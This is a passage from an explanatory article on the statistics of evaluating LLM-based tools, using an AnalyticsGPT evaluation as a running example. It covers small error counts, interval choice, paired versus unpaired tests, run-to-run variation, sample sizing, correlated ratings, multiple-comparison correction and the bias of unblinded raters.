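The breakdown is still useful for deciding what to investigate next. The tool plausibly helps most with users' looser requests, and an evaluator could test that by collecting another hundred of them.

### Five critical errors against one

The baseline's five critical errors against AnalyticsGPT's one are a fivefold difference, but there were only six errors in all.

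If the six errors had fallen at random among the 168 answers, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would be about 0.21 by Fisher's exact test. That test ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions, which the exact version of McNemar's test takes into account by counting only the questions on which exactly one system failed. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact version whenever there are fewer than 25 such questions.

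Ly and colleagues don't report whether AnalyticsGPT's error was on a question that the baseline also got wrong, so there are two possibilities:

| AnalyticsGPT's error | Only the baseline failed | Only AnalyticsGPT failed | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a question the baseline also failed | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| On a different question | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |

Neither p-value is close to 0.05. Even if AnalyticsGPT had made no critical errors, the baseline's five would have given a p-value of 0.0625. A significant result would have required a sixth baseline error.

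In their introduction, Ly and colleagues claim that AnalyticsGPT "consistently outperforms" the baseline in robustness, among other things. It made fewer errors than the baseline, but the counts are too small to establish that claim. Its extra stages for preparing queries could plausibly prevent errors, and someone who finds that explanation convincing can reasonably expect it to fail less often. The counts alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from slightly higher than the baseline's to about 11 percentage points lower. If the true rates matched the observed ones, detecting the difference with 80% power would take roughly 160 to 240 questions, depending on how often both systems fail on the same questions.

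What if a system makes no errors at all? If its true error rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n:

| Questions without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An assistant that answered all 84 questions without a failure could still fail on one question in 29. At that rate, users of a busy product would run into failures every day.

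### Confidence intervals for small sets

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this works with few questions. They simulated right-or-wrong results for systems whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the ±1.96 interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and with fewer questions it did so even less often.

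For one critical error in 84, the normal approximation gives an interval from −1.1% to 3.5%, although an error rate cannot be negative. For no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the system could never fail. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 0.2% to 6.4% for AnalyticsGPT's one error and 2.6% to 13.2% for the baseline's five. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all error rates as equally likely and then updates on the results.

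Miller, by contrast, uses the normal approximation throughout. The disagreement is mostly about the number of questions. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands. An evaluation with 84 questions is small enough for their objection to apply.

Their simulations don't cover scores from 1 to 5. Arawjo tested intervals on these scores as well, in simulations with 15 to 100 items, and judged each method by its worst result as well as its average. A method can be right 95% of the time on average and still fail badly on one kind of data.

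| Result to report | Recommended interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One error rate | Wilson | It contained the true value at least 91% of the time in every scenario, while the normal approximation fell to 17% in the worst |
| One system's mean on a 1–5 scale | A t interval calculated on a transformed scale (logit-t) | It was slightly narrower than a plain t interval and more reliable |
| Difference between two error rates on the same questions | Bonett-Price, which adds one artificial disagreement in each direction | A rival gave narrower intervals but fell to 80% in its worst case, against 92% |
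| Difference between two 1–5 scores on the same questions | Bayesian normal-inverse-gamma, which adds a weak assumption about the average and spread of the differences | It was narrower than a plain t interval, with a worst case of 87% against 74% |

The plain t interval, which is the normal interval with a small-sample adjustment, averaged 95% coverage for paired 1–5 scores. Its failures probably come from samples with many ties. If both systems score 5 on nearly every question, s_d is close to zero and the interval has almost no width. This is some risk for high-scoring systems such as AnalyticsGPT and its baseline, especially within a single question type. With all 84 questions, a plain t interval for the gap would usually be fine.

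Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap draws new samples at random from the existing questions and measures how much the average varies between them. It is popular because it needs no formula, but a small sample may contain none of the rare failures that matter, and resampling can't add them. On paired yes/no results, intervals from the common version contained the true difference only 78% of the time on average. The minimum of 15 in Arawjo's software applies here too, so it would not give an interval for a question type with ten questions.

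### Why significant gaps from small sets are often too large

Suppose the tool's true advantage is 0.2 points and s_d is 1. With 84 questions, only an observed gap above 0.21 is significant. Every significant result in the tool's favour therefore overstates the advantage, and an observed gap of exactly 0.2 is not significant.

| Questions | Chance of a significant lead | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
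|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 34 | 21% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 84 | 45% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 196 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Observed gaps average out to the true gap for a question set of any size. The overstatement comes from looking only at the significant gaps, which are all readers see when developers advertise those and drop the rest. With ten questions, a significant result would on average show almost four times the true advantage.

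Ly and colleagues published all four gaps, which limits the problem. But anyone who quotes only coverage and claim validity is picking the two largest, and should expect somewhat smaller gaps if the study is repeated with new questions. How much smaller depends on the true gaps. If those are about 0.4, the measured gaps would shrink little or not at all.

### New questions and repeated runs

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an evaluation has a second source of chance variation. On another day, the baseline might have confused its identifiers on three questions, or on seven. The formula for the standard error separates the two sources:

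SE² = (ω² + σ_T²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the systems, σ_T² and σ_B² are the variances between each system's runs on the same question, and K is the number of runs per question. Adding questions reduces every term, but adding runs reduces only the σ terms. The differences from a single run already include both kinds of variation, so a confidence interval computed from them needs no extra adjustment for variation between runs.

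Scores can vary enough between runs to create false findings. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. When its developers removed components that run after the ranking and can't affect it, accuracy on 624 cases still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points because they had run the model again. An ablation of AnalyticsGPT's planner could produce a spurious effect in the same way. Scores vary most on small question sets. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, almost 90% of results changed by less than a point between runs, but the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a benchmark with 100 questions.

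The LLM judge can add variation of its own. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, reports standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.95 points from running the judge three times on the same output, and 0.70 and 1.21 points from rerunning the agents. It concludes that both sources of variation are small because the models kept their order. This shows that the order is stable on those tasks, but a different set of tasks could still reverse it.

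Repeated runs add only a little precision to a single system's score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval around the typical model's score by 14%, and would not have narrowed any model's by more than 23%. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent questions would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be.

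Repetition helps more when comparing two systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded that between questions. On a set of 164 programming questions, the difference between two typical models had to be 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averaged many runs. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding. Question difficulty accounts for most of the variation in a single score, but pairing cancels much of it, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of what is left.

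When experts do the grading, though, a second answer to an old question takes as long to grade as an answer to a new one. Suppose s_d is 1 and half the variance comes from differences between runs. Running both systems twice on 84 questions would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 0.31 to 0.26, while running them once on 168 questions would reduce it to 0.22 for the same amount of grading. Repeated runs make more sense when new questions are hard to find or a program does the grading.

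*ReasonBENCH* (2025) finds that results still vary between runs when the model's temperature is set to zero. Miller advises against this setting because it changes the system under test and can increase the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, that variation triples.

### Choosing the number of questions in advance

The formula for the smallest detectable gap also gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ:

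n = (2.80 × s_d / δ)²

| Gap to detect | s_d = 0.8 | s_d = 1.0 | s_d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 32 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 88 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 196 | 441 |
| 0.1 | 502 | 784 | 1,764 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions. An evaluator can choose a size in six steps:

1. **Decide what gap would matter.** If the team would release the tool for an improvement of 0.3 points but not for 0.1, the set has to detect 0.3. A gap from an earlier small study is a poor target, because it is likely to be too large.
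2. **Estimate s_d from a pilot.** Both systems answer about 30 questions from outside the test set, and experts score them. With 30 questions, a measured s_d of 1.0 could really be anything from 0.8 to 1.3, so it is sensible to plan for about 30% more questions than the formula gives.
3. **Use the differences themselves.** Kotawala shows that several standard calculators give half the required number if the user enters an unpaired comparison and then multiplies the result by 1 − r. In one example they give 515 questions instead of 1,028.
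4. **Size each subgroup separately.** To detect a gap of 0.5 within each of six question types, with an s_d of 1, the evaluator needs 32 questions per type, or 192 in all. If that is too many, it is better to choose one or two types that matter and describe the rest without comparing them.
5. **Check the rare failures.** If an error rate above 1% would be unacceptable, the set needs about 300 questions, even if far fewer would do for the rubric scores. A quick check for missing data takes less time than full scoring, so the extra questions may need only that.
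6. **Compare the total with the experts' time.** At ten minutes an answer, 196 questions with two answers each would take each expert about 65 hours. If only 84 are affordable, the evaluator can calculate the detectable gap beforehand and decide whether the study is still worth running.

The team should fix the number of questions before scoring starts. If it keeps adding questions until a gap becomes significant, it is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one, because the ordinary p-value doesn't account for repeated testing.

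## Running significance tests on rubric scores

Teams usually want to know whether chance could explain the tool's lead. Ly and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney U test on each criterion and got p-values of 0.00004 for coverage, 0.0009 for claim validity, 0.08 for coherence and 0.20 for verifiability. They chose this test because the scores don't follow a bell curve. But the version they used treats every rating as an independent observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It also doesn't account for both systems answering the same questions, which usually makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

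### What a p-value means

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the observed one, if there were really no difference and the test's other assumptions held. For coherence, the p-value of about 0.08 means that if both systems' ratings came from the same distribution and every rating were independent, about 8% of repeated evaluations would produce a U at least this extreme in either direction.

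A p-value isn't the probability that the systems are equally good. Suppose a team tests 100 changes to its product, 10 of which really help, and each test has 80% power. At the 5% level, the team will get about 8 correct significant results and 4.5 false ones (5% of the other 90), so about 36% of its significant results will be wrong. This share can't be calculated from a single p-value, which doesn't account for how plausible an improvement was before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misreadings of this kind.

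A small p-value doesn't mean a large improvement, since with enough questions even a gap of 0.02 points would be statistically significant. It also can't show that the scores measure what they are meant to measure. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that people who see confidence intervals make fewer flat statements about whether an effect exists and talk more about how large it might be. Many of them still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

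### Four tests on six questions

Suppose one rater scores a baseline and a tool on six questions. In both cases below, the tool's scores are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, but the cases differ in which question gets which score.

| Question | Baseline | Tool, case 1 | Difference | Tool, case 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | +1 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | +2 | 5 | +3 |
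| D | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| E | 4 | 5 | +1 | 5 | +1 |
| F | 4 | 5 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

The **Mann-Whitney U test** compares each of the tool's scores with each of the baseline's, 36 comparisons in all, and counts 1 when the tool's score is higher and ½ for a tie. Here U is 27.5, and it would average 18 if there were no difference. To get an exact p-value, a program splits the twelve scores into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways. U is at least 9.5 away from 18 in 154 of them, so p is 154/924, or 0.17. The test does not use the question column, so the result is the same in both cases.

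The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses separately. In case 2, the four one-point differences share rank 2.5, the two-point difference gets rank 5 and the three-point difference gets rank 6. The ranks add up to 21, and the only loss contributes 2.5. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Ten of these are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so p is 0.16. In case 1 the tool wins every time, and only two patterns, all wins and all losses, are as lopsided, so p is 0.031.

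A **permutation test** flips the same signs but uses the average difference instead of the ranks. Here it gives the same p-values as the signed-rank test. The two can differ on larger sets because a four-point loss counts four times as much as a one-point loss in an average, but not in a ranking.

The **paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error.

| Test | Case 1 | Case 2 |
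|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney U | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.031 | 0.16 |
| Permutation | 0.031 | 0.16 |
| Paired t | 0.0009 | 0.08 |

In case 1, the questions vary a lot in difficulty but the tool's lead barely varies, so the paired tests give much stronger evidence than the Mann-Whitney test. The t-test's p-value of 0.0009 is too small to trust, though, because the test assumes that the average difference follows a known bell-like curve, and six whole-number differences are too few to justify that. With six questions, the exact tests can't give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031.

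The choice between the paired tests matters less on larger sets. In Arawjo's simulations of small evaluations, the signed-rank test and the paired t-test both controlled false positives well and had good power. The permutation test also kept false positives near or below the intended rate. Arawjo picks the signed-rank test as the default for 1–5 scores, partly because it is slightly more cautious on the smallest sets.

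Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, object that the signed-rank test subtracts scores before ranking them, and so assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. On the AnalyticsGPT coverage scale, going from 1 to 2 means no longer ignoring a key part of the question, while going from 4 to 5 means adding material the question didn't ask for. The sign test avoids the assumption by counting only wins and losses, but it ignores the size of each difference. In case 2 its p-value is 0.22. The objection is correct, but an evaluator whose main result is a difference between means has already assumed equal steps, and a paired test adds little to that assumption.

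Unpaired tests remain common. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists Mann-Whitney U among the suitable tests for comparing tools. It is suitable when each tool has a separate set of questions. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers on human-computer interaction and counted 34 uses of this test under its other name, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compared with 61 of the signed-rank test and 54 of the paired t-test.

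### Ordinal models with question and rater effects

Unequal steps between rubric scores can change which system has the higher mean. If system A scores 5, 5 and 1 and system B scores 4, 4 and 4, B has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.7. If a 5 were worth twice as much to users as a 4, and so counted as 8, A would lead by 5.7 to 4.0. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that collecting more data can't fix this kind of error.

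An ordinal model uses only the order of the levels and estimates the size of the steps from the data. The version in that paper, the many-facet Rasch model, amounts to

log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

where θ is the system's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, ρ is the rater's severity and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k to k + 1. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give the baseline's answer a 4 or a 5. If the tool's θ is 0.7 higher, a 5 becomes twice as likely as a 4 for its answer to the same question, because e^0.7 is about 2. A rater whose severity is 0.7 higher would cancel that advantage exactly.

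The severity term helps most when different raters score different answers. In the AnalyticsGPT evaluation, every rater scored both systems on every question, so a rater's constant severity cancels out of the difference between the systems' scores even without the term.

A model with only these four terms would still overstate the evidence, because it has no term for the particular faults of an answer, which all three of its raters see. The evaluator has to add a term for each answer or let the tool's lead vary from question to question. Syiem and Velloso recommend a closely related family, cumulative link mixed models, which can include such terms, and demonstrate them in R. They found only ten uses of cumulative link models, with or without mixed effects, in their sample of 94 papers.

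These models also need raters who vary their scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits Rasch models to ratings of summaries, first checks that both the people and the language models used all five levels of the scale. AnalyticsGPT's jury would probably fail that check, since it apparently gave all of the tool's answers the same score for coherence and for claim validity. Such uniform scores would provide little information for estimating the jury's severity.

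### How many ratings the AnalyticsGPT tests used

The estimate of 252 ratings per system comes from the published values of U, which can't exceed the number of comparisons. With two ratings per question, each system would have 168 ratings, giving 168² = 28,224 comparisons. U for coverage is 37,821.5, so each question must have more than two ratings per system.

The published U values are consistent with three ratings but not four. Three ratings give 252 per system and 63,504 comparisons, so U would average 31,752 if there were no difference between the systems. All four published values are above that, as expected for the tool with the higher means. With four ratings, the average would be 56,448, and a U of 37,821.5 would mean that the baseline had scored higher, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

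The p-values fit as well. Without ties, the standard deviation of U would be 1,635 and the p-value for coverage would be 0.0002. Ties reduce the standard deviation. The published p-value of 0.00004 implies a standard deviation of about 1,481, which is what one would expect if roughly 55% of the ratings were 5s.

Only 252 of the 63,504 comparisons are between scores the same rater gave for the same question. Two thirds of all the comparisons are between different raters' scores, such as the lenient jury's score for one system and an expert's score for the other.

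### Correlated ratings and ignored pairs

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the most extreme form of the first problem. If an evaluator runs a benchmark several times, gets identical results and counts each run as new data, the p-value can become as small as the evaluator likes. The critical retrieval errors in the AnalyticsGPT evaluation show how fast this happens. Suppose the baseline alone failed on five questions and AnalyticsGPT alone on one:

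| Copies of the same results | Only the baseline failed | Only AnalyticsGPT failed | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |

Three raters aren't three copies, so the effect on the rubric scores is milder. Its size depends on r, the average correlation between two raters' scores for the same answer. Pairing works in the opposite direction and depends on q, the average correlation between a score for the tool's answer and a score for the baseline's answer to the same question. If the ratings are equally spread for both systems, the true variance of the gap is

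1 + 2r − 3q

times the variance that the unpaired test assumes. The 2r is there because each rating shares its answer with two others, and the 3q because it shares its question with three ratings of the other system. For a rank test, r and q are correlations between ranks. The table applies the formula to the published results:

| r | q | Variance multiplied by | p for coverage | p for claim validity |
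|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 (as published) | 0.00004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.00009 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.000005 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.018 | 0.055 |

The last row is the worst case, in which the three raters always agree and pairing doesn't help. Even then, coverage is significant, and claim validity falls just short of significance.

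Averaging the published kappas over the three pairs of raters gives a rough r of 0.17 for coverage and 0.09 for claim validity. Both values are low mainly because the jury agreed poorly with the experts. Poor agreement is bad for the scores, but it makes the ratings closer to independent, so the overstatement is probably modest.

The published p-value for coverage is too small if q is below about 0.11 and too large if q is above it. Nobody outside the project can tell which, because the paper gives averages, spreads and kappas for each system separately, and these don't show whether the two systems did well on the same questions. Differences in severity also matter, because they add noise to an unpaired test but cancel in a paired one. Working out the net effect would require the individual scores.

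### When pooling votes changes the verdict

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this choice can matter. They had ten LLM judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompts) pick the better of two responses. They then drew thousands of panels of 100 response pairs and tested each panel twice, once counting all 1,000 votes as independent (the pooled test) and once counting each response pair as one observation.

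On one category of the benchmark, the pooled test was significant in 79% of panels and the pair-based test in 52%. Only the pooled test was significant in about 28% of these panels, compared with 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise instructions. In one panel, the same 1,000 votes gave a z-score of 2.03 when pooled (p = 0.04) and 1.52 when analyzed by pair (p = 0.13).

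The extra significant results weren't necessarily false, because the benchmark's labels marked one response in every pair as better. But where there was no difference, the pooled test would produce too many false positives. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the true variance about 2.85 times what the pooled test assumed. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them about 25% of the time. For three raters with an r of 0.17 and no gain from pairing, the rate would be about 9%.

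Adding raters makes each answer's average score more precise, but it also makes a significance test on the pooled ratings less trustworthy, because it adds more ratings that aren't independent. A team using ten judges can avoid this problem by averaging their scores for each answer before testing.

### How large the differences are

Dividing U by the number of comparisons gives the chance that a randomly chosen tool rating is higher than a randomly chosen baseline rating, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

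| Criterion | U | Chance that the tool's rating is higher | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 37,821.5 | 0.60 | 19 percentage points |
| Coherence | 34,180.0 | 0.54 | 8 |
| Verifiability | 33,674.5 | 0.53 | 6 |
| Claim validity | 36,446.5 | 0.57 | 15 |

These advantages are modest. If someone saw one coverage rating from each system and guessed that the higher one came from AnalyticsGPT, tossing a coin for ties, they would be right about 60% of the time. Correlation between ratings doesn't bias these figures, but it makes them less certain than they would be with 252 independent ratings.

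The share of questions on which each system did better is more useful to a buyer than the 0.60, and calculating it requires the paired scores. The 0.60 doesn't mean that AnalyticsGPT gave the better answer to 60% of the questions. In the six-question example, U/36 is 0.76 in both cases, but the tool does better on all six questions in one case and on five in the other.

### Why a test on means disagrees

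If the published spreads describe the 252 ratings, a reader can also run an unpaired t-test on the means. It makes all four gaps significant:

| Criterion | Gap in means | Rank test (published) | Test on means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.34 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Verifiability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Claim validity | 0.37 | 0.0009 | 0.00002 |

One test depends on how far apart the scores are, while the rank test depends only on their order. A baseline score of 1 against a tool score of 5 puts the baseline's total four points further behind the tool's, but the rank test counts it as one lost comparison, the same as a 4 against a 5. The following counts are invented to match the published means and spreads for coherence. With these counts, the rank test gives U = 34,179.5 and p = 0.08.

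| Score | Baseline ratings | AnalyticsGPT ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 168 |
| 4 | 63 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |

The systems have similar numbers of 5s and 4s, and much of the gap in means comes from the baseline's eleven 1s. If those had been 3s, the gap would fall from 0.21 to 0.12 and the p-value of the test on means would rise from under 0.01 to 0.05. The rank test's p-value would rise only from 0.08 to 0.09.

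The actual counts may differ, but the baseline's larger spread on every criterion suggests that it had more very low scores. Five critical errors, each scored by two experts, could produce ten such scores. The significant result for coherence would then depend on about five answers, but the test on means, like the published test, would treat their scores as ten or more independent ratings. With an r of 0.2 and no gain from pairing, the p-value for verifiability in the test on means rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

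The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, with the rank test significant even though the means are equal. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated skewed data in which two groups had equal means and medians but slightly different spreads. When the standard deviations differed by 10% and each group had 1,000 observations, the rank test could be significant more than 90% of the time on heavily skewed data. The distributions did differ in shape, but it would have been wrong to read the result as a difference in means.

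For a research-analytics assistant, an answer that scores 1 may harm the user much more than an improvement from 4 to 5 helps, which is a reason to prefer a test of means. Either test is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the scores. A team that runs both and publishes the more favorable one could report four significant results instead of two.

### Correcting for four criteria

Testing four criteria at the 5% level would give a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false positive if the systems were equally good and the tests were independent.

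Holm's method brings this back to 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3 and the next by 2, leaves the largest unchanged, and then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. For the published rank tests, the corrected p-values are 0.0002 for coverage, 0.003 for claim validity, 0.16 for coherence and 0.20 for verifiability. The correction doesn't change which of Ly and colleagues' results are significant. All four tests on means also remain significant, with corrected values of 0.02 or less, so the choice of test matters much more here than the correction does.

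Holm's method works whether or not the criteria are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they are, and rubric criteria usually are. The correction has to cover every comparison the team ran, including those the team doesn't plan to publish. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published accuracy of nine language models on 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

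A team can avoid the correction by naming one primary criterion in advance. If wrong claims would do the most damage, claim validity is the obvious choice, and the other three become supporting evidence.

### Seven scores from three tasks

A second way to get the unit of analysis wrong is to treat criteria as though they were questions. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built *StatABench*, a benchmark of how well language models do statistical analysis. In part of it, models write long modelling reports, which an LLM judge scores on seven criteria. To check that the judge could tell a strong model from a weaker one, they ran both models on three tasks, averaged each model's scores on each criterion over the tasks, and applied a signed-rank test to the seven pairs of averages. They report a p-value of 0.016 and call the difference statistically significant despite the small sample.

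The stronger model scored higher on all seven criteria, by 0.15 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven differences can have 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs, and in two of these all the signs match, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. The test would have given this p-value for any seven wins out of seven, however small the differences.

The seven averages aren't independent, because the same judge scored the same reports on every criterion. If one model had been lucky with the three tasks, all seven of its averages would probably have been higher. A test that supports a claim about new tasks has to count each task as one observation. With three tasks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a signed-rank test is 2/8, or 0.25. The test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six tasks.

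Zhu and colleagues may well be right that their judge can distinguish the two models, since the gaps are large and one model is much bigger than the other. They could report the seven gaps as a description of what happened on three tasks, without the p-value, which adds nothing to that description.

### A recommended analysis

For an evaluation like AnalyticsGPT's, in which the same experts score both systems on every question, the following steps avoid these problems:

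1. Before scoring starts, choose the test and either one primary criterion or a correction for all four.
2. Use the experts' scores. If LLM judges scored additional answers, correct their scores against the experts' first.
3. On each criterion, average the experts' scores for each answer and subtract the baseline's average from the tool's. This leaves 84 differences per criterion, one for each question.
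4. Report the mean difference with its paired confidence interval, and the number of questions on which the tool scored higher, lower and the same.
5. Run a permutation test that flips the signs of the 84 differences. It tests the mean, which is the figure in the headline. There are far too many patterns to list, so a program samples them at random. With 9,999 samples the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.
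6. If several questions come from one template, flip their signs together. Miller's clustered standard errors do the same job for the confidence interval.
7. Apply Holm's method to the four p-values, unless there is a primary criterion.
8. Fit an ordinal model as a check. If it disagrees with the permutation test about which system is better, the result depends on how far apart the score levels are, and readers should know that.

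Step 5 could use the signed-rank test instead. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, which helps if those scores are mistakes but is a drawback if they reflect real failures. It also usually drops questions on which the systems tie, and high-scoring systems tie often.

With invented figures, the result for one criterion might read: "The tool's mean coverage score was 0.30 points higher across 84 questions (95% interval 0.09 to 0.51, p = 0.005, or 0.02 after correction). It scored higher on 36 questions, lower on 18 and the same on 30."

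The team should also publish the individual scores. For AnalyticsGPT, that means 2,016 scores, covering 84 questions, two systems, three raters and four criteria. The text of customers' questions can stay private, since a question number is enough to pair the scores. Ly and colleagues could run every step on data they already have.

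## How evaluator bias changes the gap between tool and baseline

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap in scores. The raters may still have made errors that favour one system, and no significance test can detect those. For any criterion,

observed gap = true gap + (e_T − e_B) + sampling error

where e_T is the raters' average error on the tool's answers and e_B is their average error on the baseline's. An error is the score a rater gives minus the score the answer deserves. The difference e_T − e_B is the differential bias. If raters score the tool's answers 0.5 points too high on average and the baseline's 0.2 points too high, the differential bias is 0.3, and two equally good systems will appear to be 0.3 points apart.

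Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the bias, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. If the tool and the baseline are equally good, a differential bias of 0.2 points in the tool's favour produces a statistically significant lead as often as a real advantage of that size would, and with 1,000 questions it almost always does.

### When equal leniency cancels

Leniency towards both systems cancels out of the gap, as severity does, except at the top of the scale. Here are invented scores for five questions:

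| Rater | Tool | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 (mean 4.2) | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 (mean 3.6) | 0.6 |
| One point too lenient | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 (mean 4.8) | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 (mean 4.4) | 0.4 |
| Two points too lenient | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (mean 5.0) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 (mean 4.8) | 0.2 |

The lenient raters treat both systems alike, but the better system's scores have less room to rise. One point of leniency therefore produces a differential bias of −0.2, and two points produce −0.4. AnalyticsGPT's lenient jury probably shrank the gaps in this way, so some of the bias in that evaluation may have worked against the tool.

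### Raters who work for the developer

The two experts who scored AnalyticsGPT's answers worked for the company that built it. Nothing suggests that they tried to help the tool, but people can unintentionally see what they hope to see. The best evidence on how much this bias matters comes from medicine, where some trials have had two sets of assessors judge the same patients. One set knows which treatment each patient received, and the other, the blinded set, does not. Because the patients are the same, most of the difference between their results must come from the assessors.

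Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes/no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (95% interval 4% to 57%). The total number of treatment failures shows how:

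| Patients | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards patients who had received the new treatment. The leniency common to both groups would have done little harm, but the extra leniency towards one group is differential bias.

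The two sets of assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Good agreement between raters therefore doesn't rule out differential bias. For example, two experts from the same company could agree closely while both favouring its product.

Other reviews suggest that the bias depends on how much judgement the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors made almost no difference on average when reviewers combined objective and subjective outcomes, but clearly exaggerated treatment effects for subjective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence as low-certainty when it comes from comparing different trials, and moderate-certainty when blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes/no outcome in the same trial.

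The medical evidence is relevant because rubric scores are subjective, but it applies only in part. The unblinded assessors knew which patients had received the new treatment, while AnalyticsGPT's experts saw neutral labels. Yes/no outcomes are also easier to distort than rubric scores. Because failures are uncommon, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients was enough to cancel the bias in a trial, but changing 3% of a tool's rubric scores by one point would move the gap by only 0.03 points.

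The figure for outcomes on a rating scale is a better guide. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases* puts the exaggeration there at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). AnalyticsGPT's coverage scores have a standard deviation of about 1.04 within each system, so a bias of that size would amount to 0.24 points, most of the 0.34-point gap. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction factor, because assessors' hopes differ from trial to trial and nobody can safely predict even the direction of the bias. For the same reason, the 0.24 indicates a plausible size for the bias but shouldn't be subtracted from the gap.

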